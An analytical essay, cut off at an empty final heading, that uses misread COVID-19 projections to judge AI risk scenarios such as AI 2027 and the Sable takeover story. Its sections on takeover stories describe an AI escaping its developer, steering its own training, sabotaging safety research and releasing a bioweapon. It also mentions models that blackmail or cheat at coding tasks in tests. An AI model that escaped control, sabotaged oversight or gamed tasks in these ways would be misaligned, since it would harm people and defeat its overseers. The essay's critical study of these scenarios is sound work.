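# What misread COVID scenarios teach authors of AI risk scenarios

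## What kinds of claim does a scenario make?

A scenario is a detailed account of one way events could go, with or without a probability attached. Governments write scenarios to plan for epidemics, floods and power cuts. Researchers and forecasters now write them about artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes assigning events to specific months or years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, modellers published figures for what would happen under stated conditions. Many readers took those figures for predictions and judged them wrong when the conditions did not hold. AI scenario writers now face the same judgement, and they often reply that readers have misunderstood them. Sometimes they are right, but critics answer that some failed scenarios were simply bad work. To tell whether a given scenario was misread or badly made, we first need to know what it claimed.

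The word "could" allows at least three readings of the sentence "up to 500,000 people could die". One reader may take it to mean that deaths on this scale are coming. Another may take it to mean that this many would die if the virus spread through four fifths of the country. A civil servant would read it as an instruction about how many deaths to prepare for. On 26 February 2020, when England had 13 confirmed cases, *Coronavirus could kill half a million Britons* (Lintern, 2020) reported the figure in The Independent from a leaked government briefing. Its opening sentence gave the figure as conditional, with up to 500,000 deaths if the disease infected up to 80 per cent of the country. The headline replaced the "if" with an "and", which presented the condition as further bad news.

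### Forecasts, conditional projections and worst cases

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, all things considered, ideally with a probability. "500,000 people will die" is a forecast, and a very different death toll shows that it was wrong. If a forecast includes a probability, a single outcome is much weaker evidence. An event with a true probability of 10% fails to happen nine times in ten, so its absence doesn't show that a 10% forecast was wrong. Judging the forecaster then requires a record of many such forecasts, or proof that the forecaster ignored something already known.

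A conditional projection is a claim about what would happen under stated conditions, meaning assumptions such as "no government intervention". In *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, the philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder (2021) uses a hurricane to illustrate how this differs from a forecast of what will probably happen. A meteorologist can say that the storm will probably stay at sea and also that it will weaken if it makes landfall, because the second statement does not imply that landfall is likely.

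Schroeder's main case is the model of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. In early April 2020 the model gave about 60,000 American deaths for the first wave, under a heading that named the assumption: full social distancing through May. The country never adopted such measures everywhere, and by the end of May it had counted 107,000 deaths. Schroeder argues that the higher toll cannot prove the model wrong, because the model was about a country that did lock down. (He thinks the public misread the Imperial College model in the same way.)

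One way to test a conditional projection is to find a place where the condition held. Schroeder points to Germany, which acted aggressively and had 9,000 deaths by the end of its first wave. Germany has about a quarter of the American population, so the equivalent American figure is 36,000. He concludes only that 60,000 was not an unreasonable figure, which seems about as much as one country can show. The other way is to check the model for a wrong infection rate or a bad statistical fit. If the condition never holds anywhere, only this second test is available, and a badly made projection can go unrefuted for a long time.

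Forecasts and conditional projections look alike. Both may be a curve of deaths against dates, and as Schroeder notes, readers can usually tell them apart only by checking the documentation.

A worst case used for planning makes yet another kind of claim. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines the "reasonable worst case" as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The officials who handled the COVID figures in February 2020 knew the difference between such a case and a forecast. In an email released from the Department of Health & Social Care (2020), one reminded colleagues that the worst case was not what they thought would happen, but "the *worst* that we think could happen". The National Security Communications Team (NSCT) included the line "Our planning is not a forecast of what will happen" in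 its draft script for trusted partners, *Covid-19 Reasonable Worst Case Scenario (RWCS)* (2020), and told press offices to have explanations ready in case the script leaked. Two days after Lintern's report, Katharine Hammond's Cabinet Office memo, *Covid-19* (2020), put the possible toll at up to 520,000 and added that the numbers were for planning and "not a prediction".

A briefing slide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows 80% of the population infected, 1% of those infected dying, and a total of 525,000 deaths. In a population of about 66 million, those percentages give some 53 million infections and a little over half a million deaths. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) called this the reasonable worst case. The chart beneath it shows weekly cases "in an unmitigated epidemic", and a note adds that advice on mitigations was still to come. The figure was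 therefore a conditional projection, calculated for an epidemic without mitigation and intended as a worst case, but the headline showed neither the condition nor the intent.

Planners get a worst case wrong when events turn out worse than the case they prepared for, or when the evidence available to them had already ruled it out. It is not wrong just because it didn't happen. This leaves much room for judgement. The same departmental email put the existing worst case for pandemic flu at 820,000 deaths, while the Chief Medical Officer had been using a figure of 100,000, whose source the email's writer could not identify.

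The British method now also includes a likelihood. In the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), assessors first write the scenario and then judge separately how likely it is within five years and how much harm it would do. The 2026 guide gives a likelihood of 5–25% for a new pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. That range is more useful to a reader than the word "could". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has gone further and recommended that governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios.

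### What AI scenarios claim

AI scenarios differ in the same way, and a year in the title doesn't reliably show which kind of claim a scenario makes. A dated scenario places its main events in named months or years, and its authors claim that the path they describe is among the most likely. The standard example is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025 as its best guess while granting that it depicted one of many possible futures. Because such a claim compares one path with others, evidence against it would be events that depart early from the path, or a rival path that was plainly more probable given what the authors knew when they wrote.

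A recommendation describes what should happen. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan in story form, calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Astral Codex Ten, calls the plan a "wish list". To refute it, an opponent has to show that following it would do harm or that nobody could carry it out, not just that governments ignored it.

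A takeover story describes how AI systems could seize control from people. It makes the smallest claim, that this could happen in at least one way. To refute that claim, a critic must show that a step in the story is impossible, not just unlikely, and that the author has no substitute for it.

### Takeover stories and their hedges

The fullest recent example is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which develops the goal of escaping, steers its own training to strengthen that goal, and copies itself out of the company. It then releases a virus. According to the review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* in The Argument, the disease is highly transmissible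 and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so people desperate for a cure give the AI computing power and access to laboratories. Sable uses both to become more intelligent, and its machines eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

Yudkowsky and Soares hedge the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at length. In the book's online *Resources for Part II*, they write that it "isn't a prediction" and that a handful of individually plausible choices is enough to make any one path very unlikely. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. In the National Academies' *Risk Analysis* (2024), analysts compute a scenario's probability as a series of conditional probabilities, each step given the steps before it. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. With twenty steps, the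 chance is about 1%.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also explains why its story looks as it does. The story begins as soon as possible because a near future is easier to write, though it is uncertain whether anything like it will come soon (*Why did you pick this setup?*). Sable's expansion is deliberately slow and easy to follow (*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*). But the site's list of questions describes the ending as an "actual best guess according to what's physically possible".

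The hedge therefore applies only to the route. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly all routes end in the same place, and they sketch other openings to illustrate this. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a much more general AI. In another, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In a third, there is no breakthrough, and AI spreads gradually through the economy until coordinated systems can push people aside. If they are right, it matters little which opening comes true. But the openings cover fast, stalled and steady progress, so a reader who watches AI develop over the next decade will have trouble finding evidence against the set.

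Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about the book as a whole. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open by noting that critics accuse their own work of endangering the world. They ask that the theory predict something about the weaker systems that come before a murderous superintelligence, rather than demanding the superintelligence itself as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite current models that blackmail people in tests or cheat at coding tasks as showing signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. A commenter under the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, in which case an argument from logic is all anyone can have beforehand.

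The commenter has a point about what evidence is available, but that doesn't make the story stronger evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this, writing that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story. A reader who finds the virus absurd therefore hasn't refuted the book. Finding it convincing shows that the pieces can fit together, but gives little other reason to believe the book.

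Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, hedges in another way. His essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* appeared on the blog Windows on Theory in July 2026. He tells readers at the start not to take "2030" literally, and explains in a footnote that any year up to 2040 would have done and that he makes no prediction about timing. He also works backwards, asking readers to suppose that the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks) has gone very badly, and then asking what could have led there. His answers are catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI, a seizure of power by a few people, a global shift toward authoritarian states, and what he calls a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up.

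Only loss of control is strictly a takeover story, but his sketch of the hot mess makes the same modest kind of claim. In that scenario, job losses turn the public against AI and slow data centre construction. Computing power runs short and goes to the richest customers. Terrorists use AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and the security services. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

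Barak guesses that if things go badly, they will go badly in this way. He also expects that things will more likely than not go well, so it would be a mistake to quote his guess as a forecast of disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a very bad outcome is 20% and that the hot mess accounts for 60% of that. The chance of a hot mess is then 12%. The 60% is the hot mess's share of the very bad outcomes and does not measure how likely a very bad outcome is.

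He also grades individual takeover stories, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend the stories as a set. He finds AI 2027 much more realistic than Sable because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability. He thinks it has become less likely but cannot fully rule it out, and he expects warning signs if the world is heading that way. In his view, present models fail in ways connected to their task, by cheating at it or pursuing it too eagerly, and mostly do not pretend to do it while secretly working toward an unrelated goal. He admits that he has neither defined this "bounded misalignment" precisely nor proved that it is the rule. Still, catching a model pursuing a hidden long-term goal would be evidence against his view, and this is roughly the sort of early test that Barnett and colleagues could not find in the book.

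### From a condition to a forecast

To get from "this would happen if" to "this will probably happen", one has to say how likely the "if" is. A standard rule of probability does the bookkeeping:

P(outcome) = P(outcome | condition) × P(condition) + P(outcome | no condition) × P(no condition)

P stands for "the probability of", and the upright bar means "given". The overall chance of the outcome is the sum of two products. The first is the chance of the outcome if the condition holds, multiplied by the chance that the condition holds. The second is the chance of the outcome if the condition does not hold, multiplied by the chance that it does not hold.

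Suppose a hypothetical epidemic has a 90% chance of killing 500,000 people if the government does nothing, and a 5% chance if the government acts. If there is a 10% chance that the government does nothing, the forecast probability of 500,000 deaths is (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.9), or 13.5%. A newspaper that reports the 90% without mentioning that it assumes the government does nothing overstates the risk almost sevenfold, even though the modeller made no error.

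The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also a conditional claim. It puts P(outcome | condition) close to 1 but gives no value for P(condition), the chance that somebody builds superintelligence. Anyone who reads it as a forecast of extinction has added the assumption that P(condition) is 1.

People need different parts of the formula for different decisions. In Schroeder's example, a hospital administrator buying ventilators needs the left-hand side, the number of patients who will actually come. A governor deciding whether to impose a lockdown needs to compare the two conditional probabilities. The administrator's number is of little use to the governor, because whoever computed it had to guess what the governor would do.

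## How were COVID scenarios taken for predictions?

Less than three weeks after the half-million figure leaked, it appeared again in a scientific report. On 16 March 2020 the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. A week later the UK locked down. Report 9 was a set of conditional projections, but Ferguson's team made it easy to misread, and critics later cited it as a failed prediction of 500,000 British deaths.

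### What Report 9 claimed

The team originally developed its model for influenza, according to *Confidence in Covid-19 models* (Nguyen, 2024). The model simulates a country where each person has an age, a household and perhaps a school or workplace, and can catch the virus from infected people in those places. The team ran the simulation under different government measures and with different values of R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.

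In the baseline run, nobody does anything about the virus. *2.2 Million American Deaths from Covid-19?*, a hostile post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reprints the key paragraph. That paragraph opens with the condition, the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", and ends with the words "we would predict" and the totals, about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

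Most of the other results concern what governments could do. In Report 9, partial measures, meant to slow the epidemic without stopping it, cut total deaths by at most about half, and stricter measures cut them by far more. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) counted sixty-four scenarios in a single table, four with no action and sixty with different combinations of policy, R0 and trigger. A trigger is the weekly number of new intensive-care cases at which the measures come into force. Across those sixty, deaths in Great Britain ranged from 5,600 to 120,000.

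In Report 9, the number of deaths depended heavily on when the measures began. With R0 at 2.6, the most effective policy led to 12,000 deaths if it began at 60 intensive-care cases a week and 48,000 if it began at 400.

Newspapers mostly ignored this range. The columnist Nicholas Kristof presented 2.2 million as the worst case for the United States. The Intercept's headline kept a condition, "if coronavirus goes unchecked", and Wired wrote that the deaths would follow if the government did nothing. But as The Volokh Conspiracy points out, Wired kept only the part of the condition about government. The estimate also assumed that private people would carry on as normal while hundreds of thousands died around them.

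### The retraction that never happened

On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths were "unlikely to exceed 20,000". The Washington Examiner said in a headline that the scientist who had predicted 500,000 deaths had revised his figure to 20,000 or fewer. Alex Berenson, a former New York Times reporter, found it interesting that Ferguson credited a lockdown only two days old. By the next day, according to National Review (2020), the story that an alarmist was walking back his predictions had spread across social media.

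Ferguson was not revising the report's estimates. National Review and AIER both pointed out that the report had included death totals below 20,000 from the start, in the columns for a country that locks down whenever cases climb. Ferguson had told the committee that his number came from the report and was "not a detailed projection based on the most current data". On 26 March he posted a Twitter thread to clear up the confusion.

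Britain's lockdown had changed how likely each scenario was. The no-action scenario behind the figure of 510,000 deaths was no longer possible, so any sensible forecast had to fall, even though the table's total for each scenario stayed the same. Ferguson told the committee, "We have ruled out some scenarios actually in our paper."

The people who mocked Ferguson for his supposed retreat missed a real mistake: his figure of 20,000 deaths was far too low. The lockdown it depended on had already begun, so it was much closer to a forecast than the 510,000 had been. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that British deaths passed 40,000 within months. That was more than double the number the government's chief scientific adviser had called a "good outcome" in mid-March. Ferguson attached no probability to "unlikely", so it's hard to say how badly the error should count against him.

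### How the report's wording contributed

Nguyen, a philosopher, objects that the team gave policymakers results from inside a simulation as if they were results about Britain. His examples include the phrase "We would predict" and a table that the team introduced as showing the "predicted relative impact" of each measure. He doesn't criticize the size of the figures or the policies that followed.

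Ferguson's team tested some of its assumptions. It varied R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 and the share of infected people who die from 0.25% to 1%, and reported that the relative effectiveness of the policies barely changed. But it didn't discuss model uncertainty, Nguyen's term for how far the simulated country might differ from the real one even if all those inputs were right. The simulated Britain had no care homes or essential workers, and nobody in it crowded into a supermarket or decided whether to wear a mask. COVID hit care homes especially hard in the early months, so their absence from the model may help explain why 20,000 was too low.

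In the team's defence, Report 9 was one of four modelling papers that went to SPI-M-O, the modelling subgroup of SAGE, the government's scientific advisers. The group gave no death totals in its joint statement. It judged some packages of measures "very unlikely" to keep intensive care from being overwhelmed and said that adding general distancing and school closures would "likely" control the epidemic. Nguyen accepts that combining several models in this way partly answers his complaint, but he says the group didn't explain how it got from four papers to one statement or what "likely" meant. His slogan for modellers is "tell me what you think (and why), not (just) what your models say". He wants epidemiologists to follow the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors state how confident they are in a finding and use expert judgement to adjust model results.

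The government's website also has a warning that the results "should not be interpreted as a forecast". Nguyen gives the modellers some credit for it, on the assumption, which he calls generous, that it accompanied any presentation of the results. The public warning, at least, came too late for that, because the government put it on a second page, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), published on 12 June. On its original page for the report, from 16 March, the government called the report the best assessment of the evidence at the time and noted that parts of it might since have become outdated, but didn't tell readers that the death totals were conditional.

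### The sceptics' case

Some critics reject the figure of 510,000 deaths even when its condition is stated, because they consider the condition absurd. The Volokh Conspiracy calls it "entirely fanciful" to suppose that nobody would behave differently as deaths reached five and then six figures. Its author had started carrying hand sanitiser and avoiding crowds in February. He also blames Ferguson for the coverage. On the day of publication, Ferguson compared the possible effects to the 1918 influenza, which killed about 0.6% of Americans, equivalent to roughly two million people today. The author found no sign that Ferguson had corrected journalists who treated 2.2 million deaths as a realistic worst case. The author thinks such numbers cost the public money, cause anxiety and erode trust in experts. They also gave President Trump an easy standard to meet, since he suggested that a toll far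 below 2.2 million would prove his policies had worked.

An economist made a similar argument later in 2020, in City A.M.'s *Why you should read the small print on alarmist Covid-19 death projections*. Deaths in England and Wales peaked on 8 April, so infections must have peaked between 18 and 25 March, although the lockdown began only on the evening of the 23rd. People had therefore changed their behaviour before the law required it. The column also cites a model much like Imperial's, which others ran on Swedish data and which projected 40,000 deaths by the start of July. Sweden, which never locked down, had about 5,000.

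The Spectator adds that the government and its advisers never went back over their figures, so the public got no sense of the margin of error.

AIER defends the baseline, because nobody can estimate what a policy achieves without a figure for doing nothing. If the model gives 510,000 deaths with no response and 90,000 with isolation, quarantine and general distancing, then the estimated effect of those measures is 420,000 fewer deaths, a reduction of 82%. But that difference also includes the effect of everything people would have done without being told, so the sceptics' objection still holds. A second baseline, in which people react to the deaths but governments don't, would have answered most of it.

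Infections may well have peaked before the UK's legal lockdown took effect, but the timing doesn't show whether people were being cautious spontaneously or following official advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* records that the government advised people to isolate, quarantine their households and keep their distance from 16 March, days before the lockdown.

The Swedish miss is harder to answer. A defender can say that Swedes changed their behaviour, so the model's condition never held there. That is probably true, and it is also the sceptics' complaint. If people everywhere react to an epidemic, no government will ever face the situation that such a projection describes. (Whether Britain would really have had 510,000 deaths without any response is a separate question.)

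Ferguson's side has a better answer to criticism of the code. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files needed to reproduce the report's tables, including a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which outsiders rerun published code. The certificate is evidence that the program produces the published numbers, but it can't show that the simulated country resembled Britain.

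### A best case taken for a forecast

In the United States, the best-known misreading made the epidemic look milder than it was. Deborah Birx cited the IHME model at a White House briefing on 29 March 2020, and within weeks it was one of the most influential models in the country. By late April, its figure of 60,000 deaths would clearly be too low. Politico called the model overly optimistic, and Vox asked why anyone was still relying on it.

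Schroeder's defence rests on the assumption of full social distancing, which meant strict stay-at-home orders, closed schools and non-essential businesses, and severe limits on travel. The model assumed that every state without these rules would adopt them within seven days and keep them until 30 May. Anyone following American politics in April could see that this wouldn't happen. Schroeder therefore thinks that 60,000 deaths was a best case, and that the public should have read it as a warning that the real toll would be much higher. If the model was right, he estimates, the failure to lock down fully caused about 47,000 deaths by the end of May.

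IHME itself did not consistently treat the figure as conditional. Its director, Christopher Murray, said "We were willing to make a forecast" and expressed surprise that most states had not imposed the measures the model assumed. In the answers to common questions on its website, IHME also wrote of forecasting and of helping hospitals prepare for the coming surge. Schroeder knows this but gives more weight to the heading, which named the condition, and to the absence of any argument that the states would comply. He blames both IHME and its readers.

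That seems a little kind to IHME. If the states surprised Murray, its director, then he had expected the condition to hold, and the 60,000 was his forecast as well as his projection. The forecast failed because he misjudged American politics, and critics who called it wrong were relying on what he had said.

The White House made a plainer mistake when it cited the model to support a short extension of distancing measures, which fell far short of what the model assumed. The early version fitted a curve to places such as China and Italy, which had responded to their outbreaks with strict measures, so it could project little except the effects of strict measures. IHME later published several scenarios side by side, and the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub had many teams make projections for the same set of conditions.

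### Old figures and an unknown severity

On 31 October 2020, as the government prepared a second lockdown for England, scientists at a Downing Street press conference showed death projections from several models. The projections were at least three weeks old, so *SAGE models overestimation of deaths* (Howdon and Heneghan, 2020) could compare them with deaths the following day. The model from Public Health England and Cambridge projected about 1,000 deaths for 1 November, while the government's website showed an average of just over 200.

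The two critics estimated about 486 deaths for the Imperial model, 266 for the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's and 234 for Warwick's. These figures are approximate because the critics had no access to the raw data and used software to read the values off the chart. Nobody had peer-reviewed their analysis either. But an error in reading the chart would not explain the difference between 200 and 1,000.

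A condition seems to explain this gap less well than it explains the gap in Report 9. The models may have assumed no new measures, and England had tightened some local rules in October, but that would apply to all four models, and two of them had little gap to explain. Newer numbers were also available, because the MRC Biostatistics Unit at Cambridge was revising its projections every week. On 12 October it projected 588 deaths for the 30th, on 21 October it projected 324 for the 31st, and on 28 October it projected 241 for 5 November. So three days before the press conference, officials could have had a projection close to the real number of deaths.

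Whoever put the old curves on the slide can be blamed for it, but the modellers can't, because on 9 October they couldn't have known what the data would show on the 28th. The Telegraph then reported that the graphs suggested England could see 4,000 deaths a day early in December, which was the top of the range. A City A.M. column describes the press doing the same earlier in 2020, when the Academy of Medical Sciences projected up to 120,000 hospital deaths in a winter wave. The column says the researchers had stated their assumptions clearly, but the media seized on the 120,000.

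The Omicron projections of December 2021 depended on a different kind of condition, the severity of the new variant. Omicron spread much faster than earlier variants, and modellers had to assume a severity before they could estimate it from hospital records. It turned out to be milder. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry puts deaths with COVID in the UK from November 2021 to June 2022 at more than 30,000, and adds that the consequences would have been "disastrous" had Omicron been as severe as earlier variants. As with Report 9, the outcome didn't refute a projection that assumed the earlier severity. But Omicron wasn't milder because of anything governments did, so the modellers can't claim that their warning prevented the projected deaths, except for any that restrictions and vaccines averted. It is fair to judge such a projection by whether the modellers also showed a milder case and said how likely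 they thought each case was.

### What the Inquiry found

Heather Hallett, the judge who chairs the Inquiry, thought the scientific advice itself was good. Her criticisms in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) mostly concern how officials asked for the advice and how the advisers reported it.

Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, told her that the government's questions were often too detailed for the evidence. He said that SPI-M-O became "overwhelmed by requests to model different and very specific scenarios and policy options". But Graham Medley, who chaired the group, complained that ministers never told it what they would count as a successful or even a "less worse" outcome, openDemocracy reported. John Edmunds, another member, said the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he couldn't tell whether they were politically acceptable. So in early March 2020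 the modellers chose which conditions to explore partly by guessing about politics. A reader who saw only the finished projections could easily have assumed that the missing options were impossible.

The advisers could mark statements in SAGE's minutes as high or low confidence, but Hallett found that they did so only occasionally. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, agreed that they should have done it from the beginning. The minutes also gave a consensus and left out dissent, which the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse thought steered ministers towards too few options. Hallett still wants to keep the consensus method. Medley estimated that it delayed advice by two days at most, and Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, argued that ministers given several opinions would ask which expert to believe. Hallett recommends that future minutes include the group's confidence, the reasons for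 any uncertainty and a range of options.

Better labels would not have prevented every misreading, because some readers struggled with the basics. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, said many ministers lacked confidence with technical material. Vallance recalled that it was "hard work sometimes" to make sure Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had understood a particular graph. Ministers also told the public that they were "following the science". Hallett observes in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that this phrase gave the false impression that ministers decided on SAGE's advice alone. Some of the scientists received abuse and threats as a result.

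The Inquiry then made one of the modellers' errors itself. Its summary states that "modelling shows" there would have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020 had the lockdown come a week earlier. That figure comes from Ferguson's team. Hallett's own statement is more careful, saying that "the evidence suggests" a 48% reduction, but neither document gives a range. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact.

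Heneghan is hardly neutral. He co-wrote the critique of the October chart, and he had attended a meeting between Johnson and "dissenting scientists" that September. But he and Jefferson are right about the summary's wording. The 23,000 figure is a conditional projection of what would have happened if Britain had locked down on 16 March. Nobody can observe that outcome, though the figure may still be a good estimate.

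### Eight errors

Readers made three of the errors in these cases. The other five belong to modellers or to the officials who present their work.

1. Readers drop the condition, or part of it, as when newspapers kept "if the government does nothing" and forgot that private people would also have to do nothing.
2. Readers quote the highest number in a range, such as 4,000 deaths a day from the October chart.
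3. Readers mistake a change in circumstances for a retraction, as they did with Ferguson's 20,000.
4. Modellers rely on a condition that is very unlikely to hold and offer no more plausible case beside it. Report 9's baseline had this fault, and so did IHME's early projection.
5. Modellers call a conditional projection a forecast or a prediction.
6. Modellers give no probability for the condition or the outcome, or use a word such as "unlikely" without a number.
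7. Modellers vary the inputs but leave out the chance that the model itself is wrong.
8. Modellers or officials go on presenting a projection after newer data has overtaken it.

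## How has AI 2027 been judged, and was the judgement fair?

Nobody can yet check the central event of AI 2027, because the year in its title hasn't begun. But critics have been calling the scenario a failure since November 2025, mostly because its authors moved their forecasts to later dates. Journalists then made errors familiar from the COVID coverage, though the authors had already made some of the same errors as the COVID modellers.

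### The story and its appendices

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrival of superhuman AI in dated instalments, several months at a time at first and then month by month through 2027. The lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on the story and its research with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. They published it on 3 April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

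AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres, and by early 2026 its AI systems make its research about 50% faster. In early 2027 the systems almost fully automate coding, and China steals the leading model. Each generation of AI then helps to build the next, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has a system far better than the best people at every mental task.

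By then staff have found signs that the AI is sabotaging their safety research, and somebody has leaked the evidence to The New York Times. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, development continues, the AI systems pass their own goals to their successors, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and keeps control, though with little margin for error.

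Appendices to the story forecast computing power, security, the goals AI systems might develop, the date at which AI automates coding, and the speed of progress after that. AI 2027 says on its front page that its goal was "predictive accuracy", and that concrete predictions would let people evaluate years later who had been right. Its authors therefore can't defend it as a mere illustration, and they mostly haven't tried.

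In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026 and recorded earlier that year, Lifland said he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. On the largest questions, such as timing and whether the AI turns against people, they tried to write down what they thought most likely. Many smaller details were individually improbable. For example, he recalled thinking there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would develop the particular goal it does in the story.

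Lifland also described how choosing the most likely event at every step leaves a scenario with too few extraordinary events. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of one. In any given month, most likely nothing extraordinary happens, so an author who always picks the most likely course never includes such an event. Yet over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Lifland thought AI 2027 had probably included too few.

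In April 2025, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 and think it had been too fast. The story left out shocks such as a war over Taiwan or a major terrorist attack because each was unlikely, but such a shock could delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough could speed it up. Harms put the expected reaction down to readers who don't understand predictions, though he also wished that AI 2027's own warning, which was in the first footnote, had been more prominent.

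### What the authors believed in April 2025

At publication, 2027 was the authors' modal year for AGI, the single year they thought most likely. Their median dates, by which they thought AGI 50% likely to have arrived, were later because the remaining probability was spread over the decades after 2027, with very little before it. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland gives the April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for himself.

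Both men therefore published a story that moved faster than they expected events to. Harms understood this at the time, as did some of the scenario's harshest critics. In the scenario's first footnote, as a commenter quoted it under the LessWrong copy of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the authors said their median was "somewhat longer" than the story depicts and called the story "something like our mode".

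AI 2027 is set in 2027 partly because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast when he and Lifland started the first draft in early 2024. By February 2025, his median had moved to 2028. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they kept the original date. He added that the whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

This resembles the October 2020 press conference, where officials showed projections that newer data had already made out of date. The AI 2027 case is milder, because the lead author's median moved by one year, which doesn't make 2027 implausible. But there were two months to say clearly on the front page that the lead author now expected AGI a year later, and AI 2027 put the difference in a footnote instead.

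### "Postponed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote, "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario." He said the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer, at "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, treated this as an admission of defeat. When AI 2027 appeared, he had called it a work of fiction rather than science and complained that such material served as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic. Now he wrote that the scenario had been a fantasy and that the United States had built its AI policy and much of its economy around it.

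Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods". If that describes Krishnan's complaint accurately, at least one person close to AI policy had taken 2027 as the authors' firm forecast, or thought they had presented it as one. Vice President Vance had also mentioned the scenario, so it mattered if this audience misunderstood it.

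"Postponed" was a fairer description than the charge that Neil Ferguson had retracted his estimates in March 2020, because Kokotajlo really had changed his mind about when AGI would arrive. He said progress had been slower than in the story, which is evidence against a scenario whose authors claimed it described one of the most likely paths.

But Marcus went further than the evidence. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. Kokotajlo's median of around 2030 implies roughly an even chance, slightly above or below half depending on when in 2030 the median falls and whether the decade includes that year. Marcus also wrote that AGI wasn't coming in 2027, but Lifland told AXRP in early 2026 that Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of that year.

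Marcus's older objection was that the future would very probably not go exactly as AI 2027 described. That is true of every detailed scenario, including those that prove useful, and AI 2027's authors had said much the same. His objection would have been stronger if he had aimed it only at the date.

Given Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts, a revision of a few years was to be expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for AGI was something like 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 in December 2022. (The first two dates are rough reconstructions from probabilities he gave for 2040.) His median had moved some four decades earlier before he pushed it back by two or three years. One can take this as honest updating or as a sign that nobody should rely heavily on any of the numbers, and both views have some merit.

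On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, AI 2027 added a paragraph to its foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". The paragraph said that its authors didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". That wording was oddly vague for professional forecasters, who had the numbers 2028 and 2031 and left them out. British modellers left their readers with the same problem when they wrote "unlikely" or "likely" without a figure.

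### The January stories

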